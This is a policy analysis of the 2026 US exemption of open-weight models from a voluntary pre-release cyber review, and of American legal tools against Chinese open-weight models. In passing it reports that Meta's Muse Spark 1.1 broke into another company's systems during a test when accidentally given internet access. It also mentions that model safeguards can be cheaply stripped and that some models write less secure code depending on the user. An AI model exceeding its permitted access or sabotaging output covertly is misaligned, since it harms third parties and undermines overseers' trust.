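In the best-known defensive case, also from a real attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. With a downloaded model, a company under attack can examine its logs without sending them to an outside service. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities as open source, called that overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as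 a ransomware gang can. They may both be right about different organisations, since few hospitals have Hugging Face's staff. Cisco has also released open-weight models, called Antares, that search code for vulnerabilities.

A few cases can't establish whether open-weight models have so far helped attackers or defenders more. The cases are also a biased sample, because the developer of a closed model can see suspicious requests and publish a report when it bans an account, while nobody monitors a copy of an open-weight model running on a private machine. LAMEHUG was unusual because the malware contained the requests to the model. If an attacker used GLM-5.3 privately to write an exploit, investigators would probably recover only the exploit and might never learn that a model was used.

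## The arguments for exempting open-weight models and for covering them

White House officials told AI companies on 4 August 2026 that the new review would not cover open-weight models. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to rival Mythos Preview at building exploits, was announced ten days later. Officials gave no public reason for the exemption, so the case for it has to be drawn from their other remarks and from a lobbying campaign companies ran in July.

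### What officials told the companies

People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, which leaves out every open-weight model. They said it also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. Three people confirmed the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

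The definition applies before release, when officials could otherwise ask to see a model. The second provision applies after release and prevents officials from citing the framework as grounds for restricting a model. As reported, it doesn't affect their powers under other laws.

Press accounts describe the framework's scope differently. Ramkumar referred to open models made by American companies, while The Straits Times reported that Chinese open-weight models would also not be tested. Both accounts would be true if the framework covers only closed models.

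The exact wording is uncertain. Axios reported in September that officials had circulated a draft and companies had sent back changes, but nobody at the August meeting could scan or photograph the final text, so participants have been relying largely on memory. Small differences in wording could matter for a model that is offered as a service before its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service 11 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. If an American company did the same, its model would be closed for those 11 days, and no report explains whether the review would cover it. A company might also announce that it will publish the weights and then take a year to do so. The Daily Signal reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act.

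The exemption may be temporary. According to the Daily Signal's sources, officials said at the meeting that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American press reports, said that exempt models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities. Semafor reported that an unnamed senior official had told reporters in July that further executive action on open-source models was possible because of concerns about China.

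By early December there were no reports of an extension. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. The Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, described the exemption as still in place. Nvidia and Meta, which both publish weights, signed the September accord, but the accord gives officials no access to their models. The government's new Super Intelligence Force could reopen the question. Trump announced the force on 4 October, and according to Crowell & Moring it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

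### The case for the exemption

Well before August, the administration had wanted American open models to spread. Its AI Action Plan called leading American open models strategically valuable because they could become global standards. The administration has also argued that these models cut costs, help academic researchers, and let companies and agencies use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside provider, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

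National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended this policy at the Black Hat security conference on the day of the White House meeting. He wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. He shared the stage with Misha Laskin, the chief executive of Reflection AI, which had recently pitched the administration its own framework for open models.

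Cairncross gave a reason to avoid rigid regulation, but he didn't explain why the government should treat open and closed models differently. The review is voluntary for closed models and could be voluntary for open ones too. If 30 days of testing is flexible enough for OpenAI, it is unlikely to be too rigid for Meta. The better reason in his remarks is that he wants American open models to be adopted everywhere, and even a voluntary review might slow them down.

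The companies made their case on 24 July in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They argued that start-ups and universities can build on open models without training their own, that competition keeps prices down, and that customers avoid depending on one supplier. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. They asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions".

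The letter does not mention testing before release. The signatories were arguing against a ban, and they counted "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" among the benefits of openness. They came closest to objecting to a review when they asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that phrase would rule out most testing before release, because an unreleased model has usually not harmed anyone.

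Most of the original signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips, and open models widen its market beyond the few companies that train the leading closed ones. Microsoft rents out computing power that customers use to run open models. Meta and IBM publish models, and Hugging Face distributes them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, another signatory, had made a similar case in April. Its paper *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) said that open tools were likely to become the cornerstone of AI development by start-ups and researchers.

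Nvidia also has unusual access to the decision-makers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the week before the exemption. When Huang lost his job in November, Trump and Vice-President JD Vance intervened with Nvidia's board to get him reinstated, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. These contacts make the lack of a public explanation more important, though they don't prove that Nvidia obtained the exemption.

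Commercial interest does not explain some of the later signatures well. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown, were missing from the original list. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signing a letter against "premature" restrictions commits a closed-model company to very little, since it can still support any restriction it considers timely.

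### The case for coverage

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse them.

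Amodei wants mandatory testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them, but he thinks the tests should determine how risky each model is and whether its developer can reduce the risk.

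He agreed with much of the July letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed mainly with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example came from biology, where an attacker might need only a capable model and common materials, while a defence could take years to deploy. That example carries less weight in a cyber review, because software companies can repair a flaw much faster than a government can vaccinate a population.

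The statement leaves open what should happen to a model that does badly. If developers could not publish the weights of a model that failed a test, Amodei's proposal would amount to a ban on publishing that model. He could support this and still oppose a ban on all open-weight models, but the letter's signatories could reasonably call it a restriction. His proposal also goes well beyond the August framework, which is voluntary and focuses on hacking, so ending the exemption would give him only part of what he wants.

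Anthropic sells access to closed models and was heading for a stock market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars, and mandatory testing could slow its cheaper competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the administration adviser David Sacks, say scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies. The charge is weaker because Anthropic asked for the same tests of its own models, although a rich company can bear them more easily. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called the proposal "in principle, a defensible position".

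### One capability level for every model

A third group would apply one threshold to all models, open or closed. Amodei proposes a compulsory version of this, and in July he welcomed recent industry proposals to test the most capable models regardless of openness or country of origin. OpenAI's position is close but vague. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, but OpenAI hasn't said how the framework would apply to open models. OpenAI sells closed models and publishes some open ones, so it has interests on both sides.

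The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in Congress treats open and closed releases alike, although its threshold is based on compute instead of capability. It counts publishing a model openly as deploying it. Biometric Update reported that a developer above the threshold could not release a model openly without joining the government's programme and handing over code, training data and weights on request.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade with leading developers, who want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Developers that claim this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute, a think tank that favours market competition, accepts that suitable models must fall within a narrow range, because they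 have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives but still safe enough to publish.

If open-weight and closed models face the same threshold, a company can't change its obligations by changing how it releases a model. But an open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so it poses more risk than a closed model with the same score. Based on risk alone, its threshold should be lower. A single threshold is therefore already a concession to open developers, though a reasonable one while nobody knows how much lower theirs should be.

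### Releases that nobody can undo

The strongest argument against exempting open-weight models is that nobody can recall them after release. Forkast pointed out that the framework would cover a capability in a closed model but leave the same capability unreviewed in an open-weight one, and that the risks are already in the weights by the time a developer releases a model.

Defenders of the exemption answer that open models trail the frontier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put their lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, and in August POLITICO wrote that they did not yet offer the capabilities of the top American models. This lag is a good reason not to delay most of today's open models, but it does little to justify exempting the whole category, since a model below the threshold doesn't need an exemption. The exemption matters only when an open-weight model reaches the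 threshold, which is when a review would be most useful.

Even if each open-weight model is unlikely to cross the threshold, the chance that at least one does could be substantial. Suppose American developers publish 12 serious open-weight models a year and each has a 5% chance of crossing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one model crosses the threshold within the year is 46%.

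By August, there was also evidence that serious hacking ability had spread beyond the three main closed-model companies. In the week of the White House meeting, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test. Nolan reported that a contractor had accidentally given the model internet access and that it had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta was offering that model as a service, but two months later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

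A better argument for the exemption is that it gives developers certainty. Ramkumar reported that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the voluntary review, especially if safety concerns emerged after release. "State of the art" has no public definition, so without an exemption a small developer might feel obliged to submit a model that nobody needs to test. A published threshold would reassure small developers almost as well and would still cover a dangerous open model. The argument therefore depends on the administration's decision to keep the framework secret.

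How much the exemption has mattered so far depends on where the classified threshold lies and how well the strongest American open models can hack once someone has removed their safeguards. Meta has not published hacking results for Muse Spark Open with its safeguards removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has already exempted a model that officials would have wanted to review.

### Publishing weights to avoid a review

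Exempting open-weight models could reward a company for publishing a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Nolan reported that some observers expected the exclusion to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles.

The usual reply is that few companies would give away a leading model to save a month. For a closed model that would earn $1 billion a year, a 30-day delay would postpone about $82 million of sales. Publishing the weights would let any company with servers offer the same model, and competition among those hosts would push the price towards the cost of computing. Publishing to avoid the review would pay only if it cost the company less than about 8% of a year's sales. The review is voluntary, so a company could also avoid it by declining to take part.

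This reply works for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their money mainly by selling access to their models. It is weaker for Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, and for Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models. These companies lose much less by publishing model weights, so even a small advantage from the exemption could affect a close decision. A start-up that needs attention more than revenue may be in the same position.

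There are no reports of a company publishing weights to avoid the review. Meta released Muse Spark Open after the exemption, but it had published models for years, and no public evidence connects that release with the August decision. The exemption may instead discourage companies from publishing weights if customers start to prefer reviewed models, as some open-weight developers fear. The risk that companies will publish weights to avoid the review is plausible but unproven, and officials could reduce it with little effort by reviewing any covered model offered as a service, even if its developer plans to publish the weights later.

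### The burden on small developers

A large company can assign lawyers and security staff to a review, while a start-up may have to take engineers off their work. The framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed access logs, which a small company may not have. Baker Botts reported that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned more generally against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat".

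A high threshold answers most of this objection, because most small developers would never reach it and would have nothing to submit. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make this argument for their bill. Representative Franklin, an original cosponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves out start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

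That bill selects companies by computing and spending, so it can exempt nearly all small ones. A capability threshold would occasionally cover a small company that had built a very capable model, perhaps by distilling a larger one. It should cover such companies, because a dangerous model is just as useful to an attacker when its developer is small. The government could pay for the tests and run them on its own secure machines. The computing for a hundred attempts at a simulated attack costs only thousands of dollars, so staff time and a possible delay would be a greater burden on the developer.

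The exemption also helps companies that don't need it. Nvidia and Meta are among the leading American developers of open-weight models, and either could easily afford a review. Officials who wanted to protect small developers could have exempted them by revenue or spending, as several bills do. A high threshold would also protect small developers, as long as they know roughly where it is. If the threshold is classified, a start-up can't be sure that the rule doesn't apply to it.

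### What defenders need

The letter's signatories were right that many defenders can't get the best closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few hundred organisations at most, and far more organisations write software or run networks.

Opponents of the exemption can answer that trusted partners already receive closed models early, and that governments could expand this access. A House draft bill would require AI companies to give open-source software developers access to advanced models that find and fix flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many of these developers are volunteers who maintain code used by large companies, and a programme for large firms might miss them.

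Defenders can also lose access that a company or government grants. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence lost it along with everyone else. A downloaded model would have kept working. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation had early access to Mythos Preview, a closed model, and still signed the July letter in defence of open ones. Trusted-partner access can supply some of what defenders need and is particularly useful for repairing flaws before a release, but it can't fully replace a model they control.

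These are strong reasons not to ban open models but much weaker reasons not to review them, because a review would delay defenders' access by at most 30 days. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Cairncross said the administration wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible". A month's wait would work against that, but attackers would wait too, and trusted partners could use the model in the meantime.

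The defenders' argument would matter more if the review led officials to withhold weights for long periods. The question would then be whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given model, and the few recorded cases don't answer it. Amodei and the letter's signatories make opposite general claims, and neither has shown that theirs holds for hacking. The answer may well differ between a model that mostly finds flaws and one that mostly carries out attacks.

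### Competition with Chinese models

The administration's strongest practical worry is that delays for American open models would help Chinese ones, which already have a large share of the market. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different AI models. The figure comes from a November report by two House committees, which Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. *GT Voice*, an editorial column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gave a similar figure for another service, Vercel's AI Gateway, where open-weight models handled 54% of tokens on 25 August.

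These figures exclude companies that run models on their own machines, so they may understate the use of open weights. They also count tokens, not money, and people who use such services can easily switch to a cheaper model. The figures don't show that Chinese models have 60% of the American market.

The House committees also asked the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, why they use Chinese models. The companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Manhattan Institute says American companies publish open models irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next release.

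None of these reasons involves government testing. Chinese models gained their position before the United States had any review that could slow American open models, and a 30-day test would not raise an American model's price 30-fold. Measures aimed at price and supply would probably help American open models more than an exemption would. Two House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want American open-weight developers to get more computing resources. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

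A month could still matter when open models replace each other quickly. Suppose an American model would lead open-weight models for three months before a Chinese competitor overtook it. If a review delayed the American release by 30 days and the competitor kept to its schedule, the American model would lose a third of its time in the lead. The loss would be smaller if testing overlapped with the developer's final work, and it would affect only models above the threshold. Officials would have to weigh this loss against the repairs defenders could make in that month.

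Critics of the exemption worry about China too. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, said that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese developers a "boost". Closed American models go through a review, while the Chinese open models that compete with them do not. But reviewing American open models would not remove that advantage, and it would also delay the American models most similar to the Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, officials may not mind placing an extra burden on closed models.

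Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on developers' cooperation. Whether the government has better tools depends largely on how far American law reaches. Testing American models could still be useful despite that limit. Officials could concentrate on any that were clearly better at hacking than the Chinese models already online, and let the others through after a short test.

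A review might help American models compete. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. A bank choosing between two free models might prefer the one a government had examined, even if it arrived a month later. Nobody has measured how many users would prefer a reviewed model, but officials could begin to find out by letting open-weight developers volunteer for the review.

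## Chinese open-weight models and the reach of American law

The White House could extend its review to Meta's open-weight models by changing a few lines of its own framework. It has no comparable power over Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models under the name Z.ai. American officials can still influence where Americans use these companies' models, who hosts them and which chips train the next ones, but most such measures have little effect on copies people have already downloaded.

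### Why the review cannot hold back a Chinese release

The American review works only if a developer hands over an unreleased model, and Order 14409 has no penalty for a developer that declines. An American company that takes part gains goodwill with its own government and a say in choosing the trusted partners. Moonshot would gain much less, and it would have to let an American spy agency examine its newest product, which Chinese officials might well forbid.

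Making the review compulsory would not solve this. A Chinese company can upload its weights to a Chinese repository, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and an American court could punish it only through any assets or business it has in the United States. Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to export to it. The listing did not prevent Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3, because it restricts only what the company can buy.

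Governments sometimes get a short warning, as British and American testers did when Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before the planned release of its weights. The developer decides how much time this gives defenders to prepare.

### Bans on government systems

The federal government has the most control over its own computers. On 24 July, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, though the department did not make the order public until 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. Without an exception, an agency that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own server would therefore have to delete the model. The order does not apply to the Department of Defense or the intelligence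 agencies, which have their own restrictions.

Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's app and online service, which store users' data in China. Those reasons don't apply to a copy of the model that an agency runs on its own machines, because it can run without contacting DeepSeek. He also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. That would matter for a downloaded copy, but the supporting evidence quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* concerns flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

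The order names no other Chinese developer, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Private companies are mostly free to keep using DeepSeek. The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, do not require anyone outside government to remove a product, except contractors covered by an order. A hospital without federal contracts can therefore keep its copy of DeepSeek, as can a criminal. The first public order under the Act, in September 2025, barred contractors with new or modified contracts from supplying products made by the software company Acronis to the agencies it covered, according to Inside Government Contracts'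 *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

### Supply-chain rules and sanctions

The Commerce Department has a broader power, created by a 2019 executive order, to prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using information technology from countries the government calls foreign adversaries. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating copies they already had. People who kept using the software faced no penalty, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates.

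A similar order against Moonshot could stop American companies from building new products on Kimi. It would have less effect on existing copies, because a model keeps working without updates. Commerce could go further than it did with Kaspersky and ban use altogether, but enforcing that ban would require finding copies on private machines.

The Treasury could also impose sanctions, and Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it might if Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By November officials had taken no punitive action of this kind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its online service or a commercial licence, but people who download its free weights don't pay it anything.

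### Pressure on hosts

Many businesses use Chinese open-weight models through American hosts. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer them. If officials persuaded these hosts to stop, customers without servers that can run the models would have to switch models or find a foreign host. Hugging Face could also take down the original model files.

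Copies would remain in many other places. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Pressure on hosts could also weaken security by driving users to private copies, which no host can monitor for misuse.

### Chip controls

Chip controls can delay a developer's next model, because training takes large numbers of advanced chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, and the controls can make them scarce. They don't affect the weights of models that already exist, such as GLM-5.3.

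The controls have had serious gaps. Until November, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce issued an interim rule to address this on 16 November and added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List a week later. By May, according to licensing records, the department had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In July the White House accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips.

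Luong found that Chinese labs had stayed close to the frontier despite limited computing power. The shortage may encourage them to publish weights, because a company that can't serve millions of customers from its own machines can still win users by letting others host its model.

### American companies that use Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and published their report on 20 November. They had asked Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, which used the models for ordinary business reasons, for documents and briefings.

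Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap", according to Jones's (2026) *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Anysphere released its Kimi-based coding model, Composer 2, in March and disclosed its use of Kimi only afterwards. The company has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, but it treats their output as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic fingerprint to make sure nobody has altered it.

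Three companies are too few to show how many firms choose Chinese models, though they can show why firms do. The committees concede that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product.

The report compares these models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. In both cases, cheap technology spread before officials reacted, but a model is easier to replace than a rural telephone network, provided the company knows where it uses the model. The committees say that replacing a model can still take months of work.

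### The report's evidence on security

The committees' strongest security evidence concerns attackers' use of these models. They cite GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits and say that someone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the breaches are a more serious case than LAMEHUG, the Russian malware that used Qwen for fairly ordinary commands.

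But this evidence doesn't show that Airbnb or DoorDash is in danger from its own software. An attacker could have used the same DeepSeek model against a Korean bank even if no American company had adopted it.

Uren, who reviewed the report for Lawfare, called the committees "a bit handwavy" on the danger to companies that use the models. The report warns that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, but he replied that the same could be true of any AI system. He found DoorDash's precautions reassuring.

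His criticism is largely fair, though more specific evidence exists elsewhere. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. That would matter a great deal to Anysphere, whose product writes software, but much less to a company that uses a model to sort customer complaints. The House report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that outsiders can't assess.

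Uren thinks dependence on Chinese models is the bigger risk, because they may win users simply by being cheap and good enough. The committees share this worry and say that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

### What Congress might do

The House report's 12 recommendations include extending the DeepSeek ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants could not be used to pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These rules would apply to copies that contractors and utilities had already downloaded, but not to copies held by attackers.

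The committees also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The list seems the most useful of the security measures. If testers discovered that one version of Kimi wrote insecure code, a company could use the list to find every product that contained that version.

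The committees also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models. It would provide public computing power and testing facilities, and federal agencies would buy the resulting models. Developers would get lawful access to the leading American models for training, which Uren describes as a possible framework for domestic distillation. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose it.

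Representative Gabe Evans sponsored the separate bill to promote American open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which had advanced in Congress by early September. It would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called this a double standard. The reported provisions would not require anyone to delete a model or submit one for testing. The announcements could help companies if they named a version and a flaw, but engineers could not use a general warning about Chinese models to fix anything.

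Three people told Reuters that administration officials had discussed a similar measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support.

### Export rules and published weights

The government has far more power over Meta than over Moonshot, but American law may limit what it can do to stop either company's weights from circulating.

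The Commerce Department's export regulations generally do not cover technology or software that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The department has withdrawn the AI export rule that specifically exempted published weights, but the general exclusion probably still applies to them.

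The exclusion's protection is limited, partly because Commerce can amend its own regulations. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for certain computer files that let machines produce guns. Commerce could try to add another for models that pass a hacking test. It could also argue that a model isn't fully published if its licence restricts who may use it or pass it on. The June order against Anthropic settled neither question, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed models.

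An amended export rule would also do little about Chinese weights, since they are already abroad.

### Emergency powers and informational materials

Sanctions and the supply-chain rules used against Kaspersky rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress later amended the Act so that the president can't use it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this limit to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, because the restrictions would have interfered with people sharing videos.

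A company that wanted to keep using Kimi could argue that weights are information too, because they are a file of numbers that Moonshot offers to anyone, much as a publisher offers a book. The government could answer that a model is a working tool, and that a program doesn't escape regulation just because it is stored as data. The Treasury's sanctions rules deny the exemption to exports of software that Commerce controls, but Commerce normally wouldn't control published weights. The outcome is hard to predict because courts have had few chances to apply the exemption to AI models.

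The limit applies only to powers under the 1977 Act. Commerce's order to Anthropic relied on a different statute, and Congress can pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, relying on the government's interest in stopping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users. A downloaded model doesn't collect data for its developer, so a law against Chinese weights would need a different justification, such as the models' hacking ability.

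### Whether weights are speech

The best-known precedent for treating code as speech is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, 2 to 1. The majority held that the program's source code was expression because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The dissenting judge thought the code was mainly a tool.

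The ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they decided it. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

These cases are hard to extend to weights. The *Bernstein* majority confined its holding to source code, which people write and read, but a training program produces weights, and nobody can read them in that way. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is how it shares its results.

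A court might well take a middle position. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. On that reasoning, a narrow rule for models with proven hacking ability could survive. A licensing system with secret criteria and no appeal would be more vulnerable, because it would resemble the one Bernstein defeated.

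Chinese companies abroad can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign material. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about communist publications sent by post. American users could therefore challenge a ban on Chinese weights even if Moonshot could not.

These obstacles matter most for a ban or a compulsory delay. They are a weak reason to exclude open-weight models from a voluntary review, because a developer that volunteers for a test keeps the right to publish its model.

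### China's own possible restrictions

Unlike Washington, Beijing could stop a Chinese developer before it publishes a model. A Business Standard column, drawing on press reports from the summer, said that China's Commerce Ministry had met with major technology companies about restricting exports of their best models. Legal scholars had also discussed a law that might let Beijing keep advanced systems inside China or withhold them from the public altogether.

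This would reverse a policy that has served China well. According to the House report, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers keep prices low. Under a ban, these developers would lose foreign users. A ban would also confirm the committees' warning about dependence, because a company like Airbnb could keep its current Qwen model but might never get the next one.

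The columnist thought Beijing's motives might include real security concerns, since Chinese banks and hospitals are as exposed to a capable hacking model as American ones. Beijing may also want to protect commercial secrets. Either way, a restriction would probably hold back more hacking ability than any American measure described here, although copies of GLM-5.3 would still circulate. The House committees still described restrictions as something Beijing had "reportedly considered" in November.

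### What a joint threshold would need

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and Washington said there would also be a channel for AI incidents. As of early December, there were no public reports that the governments had discussed open weights in the dialogue.

A threshold shared by the United States and China would have to measure what a model can do. A rule covering only the "state of the art" would fall almost entirely on American developers while they led, and Beijing could accept it without changing anything. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging the risks of Chinese AI by its absolute capabilities rather than by how far it trails American AI.

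Both governments would also need a test they could run themselves. The United States is unlikely to share its classified benchmark with China, so they would have to use a public cyber range and agree on the testing conditions. Each could then test its own developers' models before release without having to give them to the other government.

Open weights would make cheating fairly easy to detect. Suppose the agreed threshold is 50 successes in 100 attempts, and China reports 30 for a model it allows a company to publish. American testers could download the model and repeat the test. If they got 60, sampling error would be unlikely to explain the 30-point gap, since the uncertainty in the difference is about 13 points. They would still have to rule out better tools or extra training. If they could, China would find its next report harder to defend.

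The two governments would find it harder to agree on what to do with the flaws a model finds during the review. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the NSA, which has a central role in the American review, also breaks into foreign systems. Each government could use a 30-day review to collect ways of attacking the other. A joint delay would protect the public only if both governments promptly reported the flaws to the companies that could fix them, and neither could easily check that the other had done so.

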